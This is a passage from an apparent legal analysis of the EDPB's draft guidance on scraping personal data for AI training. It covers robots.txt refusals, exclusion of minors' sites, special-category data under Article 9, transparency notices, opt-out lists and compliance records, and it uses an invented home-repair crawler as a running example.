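### Does a refusal make the data unnecessary?

Data minimisation concerns what data a developer needs for its purpose, so it is not obvious why a site's refusal belongs under it. Suppose two forums have threads about boilers that are equally useful for training and contain the same kinds of personal data, but only one forum bars AI crawlers. If the developer needs the posts on the open forum, it is hard to see how the other forum's refusal makes its posts unnecessary.

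The board could answer that a developer doesn't need the closed forum if the open one will do. Fan and colleagues' results support this for general knowledge, where other sites made up for those that refused, but less well for medicine. The answer fails if the closed forum is the only one that discusses a boiler discontinued in 1998. Even where the two forums are interchangeable, minimisation alone doesn't explain why the developer should drop the closed one rather than the open one, so that choice depends on respect for the refusal.

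A refusal fits more naturally into the balancing test, where the board also considers it, or under the GDPR's separate requirement that processing be fair. The choice matters because in the balancing test, the developer of a medical model could argue that its interest and safeguards outweigh a refusal, whereas under minimisation as drafted, the board expects it to leave the site out. The board could resolve this by explaining in the final version how a refusal bears on necessity. Until then, a developer with a strong need for a particular site has a respectable legal argument, but would have to present it to the authorities that agreed the draft.

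### Whose wishes does the file express?

Hinfey (2026), in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, objects that robots.txt can't convey the wishes of the people whose data are on a site. Hinfey is the chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells scraping services and stands to lose if more websites become off limits, but the argument still deserves an answer. Website owners use robots.txt to manage automated traffic, and the file doesn't distinguish personal data from other content. It is written by the platform's operator, not the people who post there. Someone may publish on a social network to reach as many readers as possible, and the platform may then adopt a policy against AI.

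Lawenda's survey supports the factual part of this and suggests that Hinfey understates it, because often the website's owner has not chosen the refusal either. Defaults set by e-commerce platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of refusals, depending on the country. On platforms that refuse AI training by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to switch it on. One platform, Shoptet, accounts for more than two thirds of all refusals on both the Czech and the Slovak lists. Archived copies suggest that it added the refusal to its shops in a single update between August and September 2026. Customers who had posted reviews in those shops had no part in the decision, and the shopkeepers may not have known about it.

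Hinfey then argues that if the absence of robots.txt is not consent, as the board says, its "presence cannot be prohibition". This doesn't follow. Consent requires a clear act by the person concerned, so a missing file can never supply it. The board treats an existing file as a fact about the place where the person posted, not as the person's own objection. Similarly, swimmers at a public pool that bans photography can reasonably expect not to be photographed, even though they didn't write the rule.

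The comparison works only if people know the rule, so an unannounced default in a shop's robots.txt would carry little weight in the balancing test. Data minimisation doesn't depend on people knowing the rule, so Hinfey's complaint that the file becomes "close to decisive" is fairer for that part of the draft than for the balancing test. But the board also observes that people can do little to keep their data away from scrapers, even if they know about the scraping. A site's refusal, whoever wrote it, may be their only practical protection.

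Hinfey's point about competition is harder to answer. A large social network could shut out rival developers by editing a text file, while still training its own models on its users' posts or licensing those posts to chosen partners. The guidelines would not apply to the network's own training. Hinfey concedes that the EDPB is not a competition regulator, but it could at least acknowledge the problem and say whether a refusal to allow scraping should carry the same weight when the platform sells the data to others.

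Hinfey instead wants the board to rely more on anonymisation and pseudonymisation. These can reduce harm, but the developer applies them after copying the posts.

### The same file in copyright law

Robots.txt already has a legal use in copyright. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rightholders can reserve this use, and for online content they can do so by machine-readable means. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. The code of practice under that act, quoted by Hinfey, asks signatories to honour robots.txt files in line with RFC 9309.

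A developer can check for both kinds of refusal at once, but the legal questions differ. A copyright reservation belongs to the rightholder and protects works, so it doesn't cover a bare phone number, which is personal data but not a work. The sample file might fail as a copyright reservation, as a similar file did in Amsterdam, and still be a reason to leave the forum out under the GDPR.

It is also unclear whether a refusal written in ordinary language is valid under copyright law. German law requires refusals for online works to be machine-readable. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that ordinary sentences might qualify, since software can now interpret them, but in December 2025 the appeal court called the question disputed. Lawenda reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the case for September 2026 and had not ruled by October. In another case, *Like Company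 v Google Ireland*, the Court of Justice of the European Union has been asked whether Article 4 covers the training of language models at all.

### New preference signals

The IETF's AI Preferences working group is drafting a clearer way to state such preferences. It includes a common vocabulary, with separate terms for AI training and search, and a method for attaching those terms to content through robots.txt or the headers that servers send with each page. Chowdhury reports that the vocabulary had reached revision 07 by September 2026, and that the group had revised the draft on attaching the terms, which would update RFC 9309, in August.

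With such a signal, the owner of the repair forum could refuse training by all crawlers, including those not yet built, and still appear in search results. Nobody would have to choose between the literal and cautious readings of the sample file. The signal would still be only a request, because the group's charter excludes enforcing it or verifying a crawler's identity. It also wouldn't show whether the owner or a hosting company had chosen the setting.

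Companies that run large parts of the web are setting their own defaults. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of the web, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers on pages with advertising for every newly added site, unless the owner opted out. Such blocks happen in the network and may not appear in a site's robots.txt file, so developers will have to record refused requests as well as read the file.

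The European Commission consulted from December 2025 to January 2026 on which technical formats developers should recognise for copyright reservations. According to Lawenda, it had not published a list by October. The EDPB's step does not depend on that list. The board introduces its technical measures with "such as", so a refusal in the IETF's new vocabulary could count without any change to the draft.

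## Leaving out minors' sites and handling sensitive data

The fifth step also removes whole websites, but based on their content, regardless of what their owners want. The EDPB tells developers to exclude types of site that "structurally contain" data about vulnerable people, such as minors, or about private matters, such as finances and location. Its only example is a site used mainly by minors.

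"Structurally" presumably means that the site's purpose or design produces the data, so that a developer could predict it without reading the pages. An app that publishes its users' running routes will show roughly where they live. A local newspaper prints somebody's address only now and then. On that reading, a developer could sort some invented sites like this:

| Site | What its design produces | Decision |
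|---|---|---|
| Homework forum for school pupils | Posts by minors | Leave out |
| Running app with public route maps | Home locations | Leave out |
| Debt advice forum | Incomes and debts | Leave out |
| Local newspaper | Occasional details about children | Keep, but filter pages |
| Video platform for all ages | Posts by adults and minors | Unclear |

The CNIL, the French data protection authority, had already made a similar recommendation. According to *Web scraping for AI training in France*, from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the CNIL wants developers to set precise criteria and, if they can't, recommends excluding such sites, whereas the EDPB asks them to do both.

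### Building the list

To find minors' sites, a developer could start with commercial services that sort websites by subject. Cloudflare, for example, categorizes sites for its parental control service. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) used those categories to describe the world's million most visited sites, which accounted for 95% of page loads in the Chrome browser. A developer could therefore get labels for most of the sites people use, but a subject label doesn't show how old a site's users are.

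Hong and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for children's sites in CommonPool, the image dataset they audited. They randomly sampled 100,000 of its web domains and found about 500 that Cloudflare had labelled "Safe for Kids". Those sites contributed about 13,000 images, mostly of toys and cartoons. About a third of the images came from a forum for radio-controlled models, a hobby that is not especially for children. The label identifies sites suitable for children, so it would probably miss a social network where fifteen-year-olds swear.

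The auditors also looked up the members of three American programmes that certify children's online services. They found 315 images from 52 of these sites and checked each by hand. Fourteen showed a child's face and fourteen contained a name. The auditors had a thousandth of the dataset, so they estimated that the full dataset held between 272,000 and 358,000 images from these sites. By the same arithmetic, roughly 14,000 would show a child's face. The programmes' membership lists are more accurate than Cloudflare's label, but they include only services that joined.

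A developer could start with both lists, then read the age rules and a sample of pages on the sites that would contribute the most text. The home-repair developer could check thirty forums this way in an afternoon, but someone crawling a million sites could check only the largest ones.

### What "used mainly by minors" leaves open

The board doesn't define "mainly". It could mean more than half of a site's registered users, its visitors, or the people who post. A scraper can rarely measure any of these, and the site's own figures depend on users giving their real age. The board doesn't define "minors" either. Most people would take it to mean anyone under 18, but the GDPR sets the age at which children can consent to online services at 16 and lets member states set it as low as 13.

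A bigger problem is that a test based on proportions ignores how many minors use a site. Suppose a homework forum has 50,000 users, 90% of them under 18, and a video platform has 200 million, 20% of them under 18. The test clearly covers the forum, which has 45,000 minors, but seems not to cover the platform, which has 40 million.

The rest of the GDPR still applies to minors' data on general platforms. Its legitimate interest provision specifically mentions children, and the board wants developers to give minors' data particular weight in the balancing test. A developer could also leave out parts of a general platform, such as its groups for school classes, but the board doesn't expect this because the fifth step, as currently worded, is about categories of website.

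### Where auditors have found children's data

Many of the most worrying examples of children's data have come from sites that adults write. In CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found children's birth certificates and passports, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. These images often came from news articles and blogs. The parents may well have agreed to the article, but that doesn't mean they agreed to have a model trained on it.

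LAION-5B, an older dataset that overlaps heavily with CommonPool, contained pictures of children from Brazil and Australia. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) notes that many of these pictures came with names, ages and locations. It also reports that Meta's training data included photos of children from adults' accounts. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024, its developers released a version without the links to the detected material.

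Excluding minors' sites would probably have prevented little of this, because it mainly protects what minors post themselves. That protection still matters, since a thirteen-year-old is unlikely to expect a crawler to collect their posts. To exclude what adults publish about children, a developer has to check individual pages and images. *A Privacy by Design Framework* recommends detecting and excluding children's images before training starts.

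### Sensitive data and special categories

In a footnote to the fifth step, the EDPB distinguishes financial and location data from health data such as a cancer diagnosis. Financial and location data are *sensitive* in a loose sense. A developer needs a good reason to collect them, and they count heavily in the balancing test, but the GDPR doesn't ban their use. The same is true of data about children, unless they also reveal something like an illness.

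The diagnosis falls into one of the *special categories* in Article 9 of the GDPR. These cover data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of its exceptions applies. The developer needs an exception as well as a legal basis, so passing the balancing test is not enough. Article 10 restricts data on criminal convictions.

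Explicit consent, one of the exceptions, fails for the same practical reasons as ordinary consent. Another exception, for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, could apply to a politician's speech, and perhaps to someone who writes about their own depression under their real name on an open blog. It doesn't apply when a forum user describes a sister's depression, because the sister didn't make it public herself. A crawler can't reliably tell these cases apart, and the board accepts that developers often won't know until afterwards whether they have collected special categories of data. Almost any large crawl would therefore break Article 9 if it applied in full.

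### What the court decided about search engines

Search engines faced the same difficulty. In *GC and Others*, decided on 24 September 2019, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the cases of four people who had asked Google, without success, to remove certain links from the results for searches on their names. One link led to a satirical montage that alleged an affair between a local politician and a mayor, and another to an article that named a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology. The third person objected to reports of a criminal investigation that had ended without a trial, and the fourth to reports of a conviction for sexually assaulting children.

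The court rejected Google's argument that the ban on processing special categories of data should not apply to a search engine, because the law contains no such exemption. But it held that a search engine is responsible for listing a page, not for the page itself, so the ban applies to it only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks, and remove it unless an exception applies or keeping it is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information. People who made the data public themselves may still be able to object because of their particular situation.

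European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out that even after the ruling, nobody had established which exception Google had relied on to process such data.

### Borrowing the ruling for AI training

The EDPB thinks the ruling "can be relevant" to AI developers, but not as a general exemption. In paragraph 73 it sets four conditions, and the developer must be able to show that it meets them all:

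- The scraping has relevant similarities with what a search engine does.
- It picks up special categories only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether and how far the material includes such data, and so to avoid collecting them.
- The developer does what its responsibilities, powers and capabilities allow to keep the data from spreading.

If so, Article 9 binds the developer only within that framework. In *Caught in the web*, the law firm Slaughter and May takes this to mean that residual processing is not necessarily unlawful without an Article 9 exception, but intentional processing always needs one.

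Suppose a company scrapes forty patient forums to train a chatbot that advises people with chronic illnesses. This wouldn't meet the four conditions, all of which have to hold. The company chose the forums because people discuss their health there, so the collection is intentional, and the company could hardly claim that it was difficult to know what the posts would contain. Good output filters wouldn't make up for this. The company would therefore need an Article 9 exception. The one for data that people have manifestly made public about themselves might cover some users' own illnesses, but not the many posts about somebody's mother or child. The company would do better to train on medical textbooks and patient leaflets, or to ask the forums' users for explicit consent.

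A second company scrapes two hundred news sites for a model that summarises articles. A profile of a baker mentions her diabetes, and a match report explains that a goalkeeper was fasting for Ramadan. The company wanted neither fact and couldn't have predicted which articles would contain them. These remarks are the sort of thing the board seems to have in mind, so the crawl may pass if the company takes the measures in paragraph 74:

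| Stage | What the EDPB expects | In the news crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Precise criteria, filters against special categories, no minors' or similarly sensitive sites | Leave out health advice columns, obituaries and youth magazines |
| After collection | Delete special categories at once, or as soon as the developer identifies them | Search the articles for named people's illnesses and remove those passages |
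| During development | Prevent extraction of the data, test resistance to attacks, filter output | Try to make the model reveal the baker's diabetes |
| In use | Monitor output constantly and respond when such data appear | Strengthen the filter or restrict the prompts that got through |

The developer must also delete such data when someone asks and gives a "plausible indication" that Article 9 covers it. This standard is sensibly low, since nobody should have to send in medical records to have a remark about their health removed. If the baker writes in, the company can delete the passage from its dataset straight away. It can't easily remove what a trained model has learned, so it would have to filter the model's output instead. The board wants developers to consider unlearning in the longer term.

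The developer may not control the last stage, monitoring, because the board assigns it to whoever uses the model in an AI system, which may be another company. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't make sure the monitoring happens.

The sensitive data in the news crawl isn't all incidental, either. Political reporting is full of politicians' opinions, and a company that wants its model to discuss them is collecting them on purpose. News sites also publish a lot about private people. Hong and colleagues found 22 captions in CommonPool that gave people's names and sexual orientation, and eight came from news sites. One caption named a high school student at a queer event. The company has a better argument for the baker than for the politics pages, where it would need an exception such as "manifestly made public" for each kind of material.

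### The 155 million pages

One widely reported figure suggests that special categories are common on the web. In *Identifying Sensitive URLs at Web-Scale* (2020), Matic, Iordanou and colleagues studied how advertisers track people on sensitive sites, not how AI developers use those sites. They ran a classifier on the 986 million English pages in an October 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. It put 15.78% of them, about 155 million, into five of the Article 9 categories: some 70 million in health, 35 million in religion, 32 million in political beliefs, and the rest in sexual orientation and ethnicity.

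The figure of over 150 million counts individual pages, on a little over four million sites, though the press release, IMDEA Networks' *Over 150 million websites among a billion tested include sensitive (and tracked)* (2020), calls them websites. The researchers trained the classifier on pages from Curlie, a web directory that volunteers maintain, and then applied it to Common Crawl. *The Silent Spill* (2026) wrongly describes it as trained on the billion addresses.

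More importantly, they measured what pages are about, not whether they contain anyone's personal data. Pages for local clinics and churches counted as sensitive, and "dental" was among the words that most strongly marked a page as health-related. A dentist's page with opening hours and prices would count, although it reveals nothing about any patient. The profile of the baker probably wouldn't, since it is mostly about bread. The number of pages with special categories of data could therefore be higher or lower than 155 million.

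In tests, the classifier wrongly labelled 6.2% of ordinary pages as sensitive. At that rate, more than 50 million of the 155 million pages it flagged would be false positives. The researchers' own spot check of about a hundred pages per category found an accuracy above 90%, which suggests there were fewer. The classifier also missed 15% of health pages and 44% of pages about sexual orientation.

The study is more useful as a guide to filtering. About 58% of the pages were on sites that mixed sensitive and ordinary content, so a list of banned sites would remove many harmless pages and miss many sensitive ones. However, a mixed site's home page is a fair indicator of how much of the site is sensitive. Half of the mixed sites with a sensitive home page had more than 70% sensitive pages, while half of those without one had at most 10%. A developer could exclude the sites with sensitive home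 pages and check the others page by page.

### Can collection on that scale be residual?

In a footnote, the EDPB defines "incidental and residual" collection as processing that the controller doesn't intend but that "will occur to some extent" despite measures to prevent it. The definition sets no maximum, so a developer could hold millions of pages containing special categories of data and still argue that they are residual, if it had seriously tried to avoid them.

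A developer that took the 2019 snapshot without filtering it could not make that argument, because it would have done nothing to prevent the collection. It also couldn't easily claim that filtering was too difficult, since Matic and colleagues classified the entire snapshot in about 86 hours on one mid-range server, and developers today have far better tools. Common Crawl's September 2026 archive holds 2.17 billion pages. If the 2019 rate for English applied to all of them, about 340 million would be on sensitive topics. A developer would find it hard to explain why it had never run a classifier over them.

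Sensitive data that a reasonable filter misses is more plausibly residual, though there can still be a lot of it. At the error rate from the tests, a filter that caught 70 million health pages would miss nearly 13 million. The developer would then have to show that no practical method would have caught many more.

An earlier position of the board makes this harder. Korff (2024) quotes the board as saying that a dataset with at least one sensitive item is deemed sensitive. Applied literally, that would put a training set of a billion pages under Article 9 if it contained one remark about diabetes. The board doesn't explain how this fits with its new approach. The two are compatible only if the borrowed ruling limits what Article 9 requires of the developer, even when the whole dataset counts as sensitive.

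### Is a model developer like a search engine?

Both copy large parts of the open web automatically, and neither wrote the pages or can read them all first. A strict ban would stop both from working. *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that models trained under such a ban couldn't give accurate answers about important political or religious speeches. Much of what is publicly known about politicians' beliefs or health also comes from journalists, who can publish it under special rules for the press. This is a good argument for covering public figures, but a much weaker one for covering the baker's diabetes, which no user needs to know about.

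*Regulating the Irreversible*, the article on the Privacy World blog, makes the main argument against the comparison. It points out that the court could be flexible because a search engine can always undo the harm to a particular person who complains, by removing the link, and the person can check that it has gone. According to the article, a trained model offers no comparable remedy.

When Google removes a link from the results for a name, the article stays online, and people can still find it with other search terms. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a baker's health does something similar, since the information still exists but asking about her by name no longer produces it. The chatbot's filter is less reliable, though. Google can remove a particular link with certainty, while a filter has to recognise every way of asking about the baker, and she can't test them all.

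The comparison is also weak because a search engine sends its users to the page, where they can see who wrote it and when, whereas a model trained on the page may repeat a claim years later without a source or a date. The court relied on the search engine's role when it weighed people's privacy against other people's freedom to find information. A chatbot that searches the web and links to what it finds is closer to what the court had in mind, but the searching happens when someone uses the model, not when the developer trains it.

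The EDPB partly makes up for these differences by asking more of developers than the court asked of Google. A search engine may wait for a request before checking anything, whereas a developer must filter before collection, delete afterwards and test the model, even if nobody complains. These extra duties are reasonable compensation when a company keeps control of its model, but much less so when it publishes the weights, because it can't then keep its filters in place.

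The board has not said which similarities with a search engine are "relevant", so nobody can be sure that training a model ever meets the first condition. A developer that can find an Article 9 exception for part of its data should therefore rely on the exception for that part, and use the search-engine argument only for the stray remarks that remain.

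## Informing people and keeping records

Even if a developer excludes every site it should, it will still collect data about people who have never heard of the developer. According to Rijo, the EDPB warns in the October summary that scraping typically operates "invisibly". Article 14 of the GDPR addresses this by requiring a controller to inform people when it did not get their data directly from them.

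### The duty and its exception

Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, sets the deadlines. The developer must inform people within a reasonable period, and no later than one month after obtaining their data. If it writes to them or passes the data to someone else sooner, it must inform them by then. A broker that scrapes a forum on 1 March and sells the posts on 10 March therefore has nine days to inform people. A developer that later wants to use the data for a new purpose must tell them before it starts.

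No developer can write to everyone who has posted on the open web, and Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to inform people "where and insofar as" doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Few developers could prove that it is impossible, so most will argue that the effort is disproportionate. In paragraph 28, the EDPB tells them to weigh that effort against how not knowing would affect the people concerned. They should do this for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards.

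The law mentions archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as typical uses of the exception, and the board says that controllers with other purposes should not rely on it routinely. However, the board applies the exception to an ordinary AI developer in one of its examples. National Law Review therefore goes too far in concluding that the board essentially reserves the exception for the listed purposes, which would rule out commercial AI training. Mondaq (2026) is closer in advising controllers not to treat it as a blanket exemption.

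### Twenty years of posts and a closed group

The board gives one example on each side of the line:

| | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training an AI model | Fine-tuning a language model |
| Source | Social media pages, forums and others | A closed user group |
| People | Possibly millions | 5,000 |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | Up to two years |
| Direct identifiers | None | Full names, email addresses, participant IDs |
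| Result | A public notice is enough | The developer must tell each person |

The developer in Example 2 also takes protective measures, such as leaving out pages where people are directly identifiable. A crawl that keeps the names on twenty-year-old posts is therefore a weaker case than the example, even if it covers as many people.

Example 3 deals only with informing people, and it doesn't show that scraping a closed group is lawful. The board's mitigating measures include excluding data behind a login, and members of a closed group would hardly expect a stranger to train a model on their discussions.

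Example 3 is also in tension with data minimisation. The board wants developers to filter out personal data with a recognisable format during collection, which would presumably include email addresses. But the developer in the example needs those addresses to contact people. It could keep them in a separate file, send the notices, and delete the file before training. It should not be able to discard the addresses first and then claim that it cannot reach anyone.

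The home-repair developer falls between the two examples. Suppose its thirty forums have 60,000 users, most known only by nicknames. It could reach many of them through the forums' private messages, but it would have to open thirty accounts and send 60,000 unsolicited messages, often to people who stopped visiting years ago. An authority would probably accept that this effort would be disproportionate. If one of the forums were a club of 400 heating engineers who post under their own names and list their email addresses, the developer could not use that argument there.

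Under paragraph 28, developers should assess the dataset as a whole, which leaves a loophole. The developer in Example 3 could add its data on 5,000 people to a dataset about millions and argue that it need not tell any of them. But the words "insofar as" in the law suggest that the exception covers only the people whom the developer can't reasonably reach. The board should say so in the final version.

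### What the public notice must contain

A developer that uses the exception must always publish the information instead, for instance in a privacy policy on its website. The French authority takes the same view in CNIL's *Informing data subjects*, which requires the general notice to contain everything in Article 14. For the home-repair developer, the notice might look like this:

| Content | Status | In the home-repair notice |
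|---|---|---|
| The developer's identity and contact details | Required by Article 14 | Company name, address and email |
| Purpose, legal basis and the interest pursued | Required by Article 14 | Training a repair chatbot to sell, based on legitimate interest |
| Kinds of data, recipients, storage period, any transfer outside the EU | Required by Article 14 | Forum posts, held by a German hosting company for two years |
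| People's rights, including the right to complain to an authority | Required by Article 14 | How to object or request deletion |
| Sources, and whether they are public | Required by Article 14, with more detail in the draft | The names of the thirty forums |
| The crawler's characteristics | Expected in the draft | The name RepairBot and the network addresses it uses |
| Searchable domain names and page addresses, with collection dates | Good practice in the draft | A search box, and "4 to 18 March 2026" |

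The EDPB doesn't explain what it means by a crawler's characteristics. The name and network addresses would be the most useful, because a forum's owner could look for them in the server's records and block the crawler next time.

The draft is inconsistent about lists of sources. In paragraph 30, the board expects the notice to list them as completely as possible, describe the types of source it omits, and explain why. In paragraph 31, giving the domain names is only good practice, although it is hard to list websites without them. In paragraph 66, the board treats an up-to-date list of scraped sites as a mitigating measure, though such measures are supposed to go beyond what the law requires. A developer probably has to name the sites when it can, and only providing extra detail, such as page addresses, or circulating the list widely would count as mitigation.

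According to a separate National Law Review article on the French guidance, the CNIL generally expects specific details when a training set comes from a small number of sources. For a small project that scrapes thirty forums, "publicly available German websites" would be too vague a description.

A developer that bought its dataset should also tell people how to contact the company that scraped it. The board recommends this for any scraped dataset, preferably with a direct link and a short explanation of how the company collected the data. The CNIL asks for slightly less, recommending that developers give the original controller's contact details at least where the dataset poses a high risk to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *The CNIL on AI and data subject information*.

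### Does anyone read the notice?

National Law Review objects that a notice on the developer's website is "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". Neither it nor the board gives figures, but the objection is plausible, because someone who asked a question online about a dripping tap in 2014 has no reason to visit the website of a company founded in 2025.

The notice can still help that person if somebody else reads it. A forum owner who finds the forum on the list of sites can warn its users or block the crawler. Journalists and privacy groups can compare the list with the company's other statements, and an authority can ask about a site that looks out of place. These readers need the sites' names, so the criticism fully applies to a notice that omits them.

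A developer can also put the information where people are more likely to see it. The law firm BCLP (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner) reports that the CNIL suggests using online articles and the developer's social media accounts, and asking the publisher of the scraped site to pass the information on. The home-repair developer could ask each forum's owner to pin a message for a month. That would take thirty emails and reach many of the people who still use the forums, but not those who have left, whose old posts are also in the dataset.

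This works less well for a crawl of a million sites, because nobody will write to a million owners. A searchable list is more useful there. Someone with a blog could enter its address and quickly find out whether it was scraped, but only if they knew which developer's list to search.

The developer can measure how well its notice works by counting visits to the page and objections received. If the dataset covers 60,000 people and the page had 40 visitors in its first year, the notice has informed almost none of them, even though it meets a formal requirement. The developer should then try another channel and be reluctant to cite the notice as a safeguard in its balancing test.

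### Lists that people can join before collection

In paragraph 66, the EDPB suggests that developers offer an opt-out list. Before the crawl starts, people could use it to object to the collection of their data from particular websites by supplying details that identify them there. A developer that doesn't offer such a list has not broken the law for that reason alone.

Suppose Anna posts on one of the repair forums as "anna1974". She enters the forum's address and her nickname in a form on the developer's website, which adds them to a list. When RepairBot reaches a post, it compares the author's nickname with the list and skips the post if they match. It therefore has to read nicknames even if the developer doesn't want to store them, and it should discard each one after the comparison.

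The list has some weaknesses:

- **Quotations.** If another user has quoted Anna's post, the crawler will copy her words under that user's name unless the developer also searches for quotations.
- **The list itself.** It holds personal data about people who care about privacy. The developer can store a hash of each entry, a scrambled code that it can compare with other codes but can't easily turn back into the nickname. Someone with a list of likely nicknames could still test them one by one, so the hashes also need protection.
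- **Timing.** An opt-out is of little use if the developer publishes the form the night before the crawl. The draft sets no minimum period, but a month or two would give people a real chance.
- **Number of developers.** Anna would have to find and fill in a separate form for every company that scrapes the forum. The board doesn't propose a shared register.

False entries are a smaller worry. If a stranger entered Anna's nickname, the developer would lose only a few posts about taps, and Anna wouldn't be harmed. The developer can therefore accept opt-outs without asking for proof of identity. Asking for proof would mean collecting more personal data from people who want the developer to have less.

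### When the developer can't tell who is objecting

After collection, the developer may not know which posts are Anna's, particularly if it has removed the nicknames. The GDPR doesn't require it to keep or gather extra information just to identify her. In paragraph 29, the EDPB explains that a developer in this position doesn't have to comply with the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access, correction and deletion, unless she supplies information that lets the developer identify her.

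The right to object is in Article 21, so it is not on that list. A developer can't refuse an objection just because its data contain no names. It still has to find Anna's posts before it can stop using them, and she has to help. If she sends links to four threads, and the developer has stored the page address of each post, it can find and remove her posts in a few minutes. If she gives only her surname, it may have nothing to search for.

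According to the National Law Review article, the French guidance says an organisation that can't identify people must state this in its notice and, if possible, tell them which additional details would help identify them. For a forum, these would be the person's nickname, links to threads, and approximate dates.

A developer should check identity more carefully before granting access to data than before deleting it, because sending a stranger a copy of everything Anna wrote could do a lot of harm, while deleting a post at the wrong person's request does little. If the developer has already trained the model, deleting Anna's posts from the dataset will protect her only from future training.

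### Keeping personal data accurate

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and up to date for the purpose in question. In paragraph 42, the board recommends three measures "to the greatest extent possible": scraping from reliable sources, recording when the data were scraped, and validating the data before training.

The board uses "reliable sources" to mean official and well-maintained ones, such as government registers and verified company profiles, as opposed to outdated aggregators. This is good advice for developing a model that will recommend plumbers, because the developer should take names and addresses from a trade register. It is less useful for a model that learns from conversations, because no official register covers what people say in them. If a forum user claimed in 2012 that a named plumber in Kassel had gone bankrupt, the home-repair developer could look for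 court records, but removing the name would be better.

The scraping date can mislead on its own. If RepairBot copies the 2012 post in March 2026, the record will carry a 2026 date even though the claim is fourteen years old. The developer should save the post's date as well.

The board describes validation as checking the format of details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and checking random samples for factual accuracy. A format check can detect a phone number with a missing digit but not one that now belongs to somebody else. Sampling can detect such errors. If the developer checks 200 statements about named tradespeople and finds 10 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. The board doesn't set an acceptable rate, so the developer would have to decide what rate is acceptable for the model's purpose. An error that hardly matters in a model for rewriting text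 could lose a plumber customers if a chatbot repeats it.

A model trained on accurate data can still combine true facts into a false statement. The board therefore wants developers to consider the model's output as well as its training data, and says that a model expected to produce personal data should comply with the accuracy principle. The home-repair developer can avoid much of this problem by training its chatbot not to discuss named individuals.

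### A file that proves the six steps

Under the GDPR's principle of accountability, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies. The EDPB repeats this in the draft but doesn't list the records a developer should keep. A sensible file can combine the documents that the board mentions with others that a developer would need in order to prove what it did:

| Record | What it helps to prove | Basis |
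|---|---|---|
| Results of the synthetic data trial, with the decision | Step 1 | Inferred; the draft asks only that developers consider it |
| Collection criteria, with every dated version | Step 2 | Draft names the criteria; keeping old versions is inferred |
| Data map and inventory | Step 3 | Named in the draft |
| Filter settings, logs and test results | Step 4 | Inferred |
| List of excluded types of site, with reasons | Step 5 | Draft names the exclusion; the written list is inferred |
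| Saved robots.txt and ai.txt files, and a log of refused requests | Step 6 | Inferred |
| Written balancing test | Legal basis | Draft names the test; the written record comes from the guidelines on legitimate interest |
| Written assessment of the effort of informing people | Use of the Article 14 exception | Draft names the assessment; the written record comes from the older transparency guidelines that the draft cites |
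| Public notice, with every dated version | Transparency | Draft names the notice; keeping old versions is inferred |
| Scraping dates | Accuracy | Named in the draft |
| Opt-out list and record of requests | People's rights | Draft names the list as an option; the record is inferred |

The draft is more explicit about special categories of data. A developer that uses the search-engine argument must be able to show that its measures are relevant and effective, and the board expects regular checks. The draft therefore comes much closer to requiring test results for a filter that removes health data than for one that removes phone numbers.

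Saved copies of robots.txt are worth the trouble because owners can change the file whenever they like. If a forum bars AI crawlers in June, the live file can't show that RepairBot was free to copy the threads in March. The crawler could record each visit automatically:

```
2026-03-04 02:11:09  forum.example  robots.txt  200  saved as 0304-017.txt
2026-03-04 02:11:10  forum.example  /members/   skipped, Disallow rule
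```

The server returns the code 200 when a request succeeds. A two-week crawl of thirty forums, with one copy a day from each, would produce 420 small text files. An authority might wonder whether the developer had edited them later, so the developer could give an outside party a hash of each day's files, and that party could confirm that the files had not changed.

The records can themselves create a privacy problem. If a log lists every phone number the filter removed, the developer still has the numbers it was supposed to get rid of. The log should instead record the version of the filter, the number of pages it checked and the number of matches. For the same reason, the log of skipped pages should name a directory such as /members/ rather than each member's page.

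The dates on these documents also matter, because the developer has to complete both the minimisation assessment and the balancing test before the crawl. If the crawl took place in March and the balancing test is dated May, the document is evidence that the developer did the test too late.

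## Checking compliance and enforcing it

A developer's own records are only as reliable as the people who keep them. The owner of a website can check some of them independently, because most web servers log every request they receive. Suppose RepairBot, the home-repair developer's crawler, visits the forum whose robots.txt closes nearly all its members' pages. The forum's log might contain these lines:

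```
2026-03-09 04:17:52  203.0.113.24  /robots.txt     200  RepairBot
2026-03-09 04:17:55  203.0.113.24  /members/anna   200  RepairBot
```

Each line gives the time, the visitor's network address, the page, the server's response and the name the visitor gave. RepairBot fetched the rules and, three seconds later, a page that it was supposed to avoid under those rules.

The owner has to compare the log with the rules that applied on that day, so they should keep every old version of robots.txt with its dates. They should also allow for a delay, because the standard lets a crawler use a stored copy of the file for up to a day. If the owner closed the members' pages at 9 a.m. and RepairBot fetched one at noon, the crawler may have been following the previous version.

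A crawler can work from a stored copy of robots.txt, so it may obey the rules without requesting the file during the period the site owner checks. The pages it downloaded are better evidence of whether it complied.

### Confirming who sent the request

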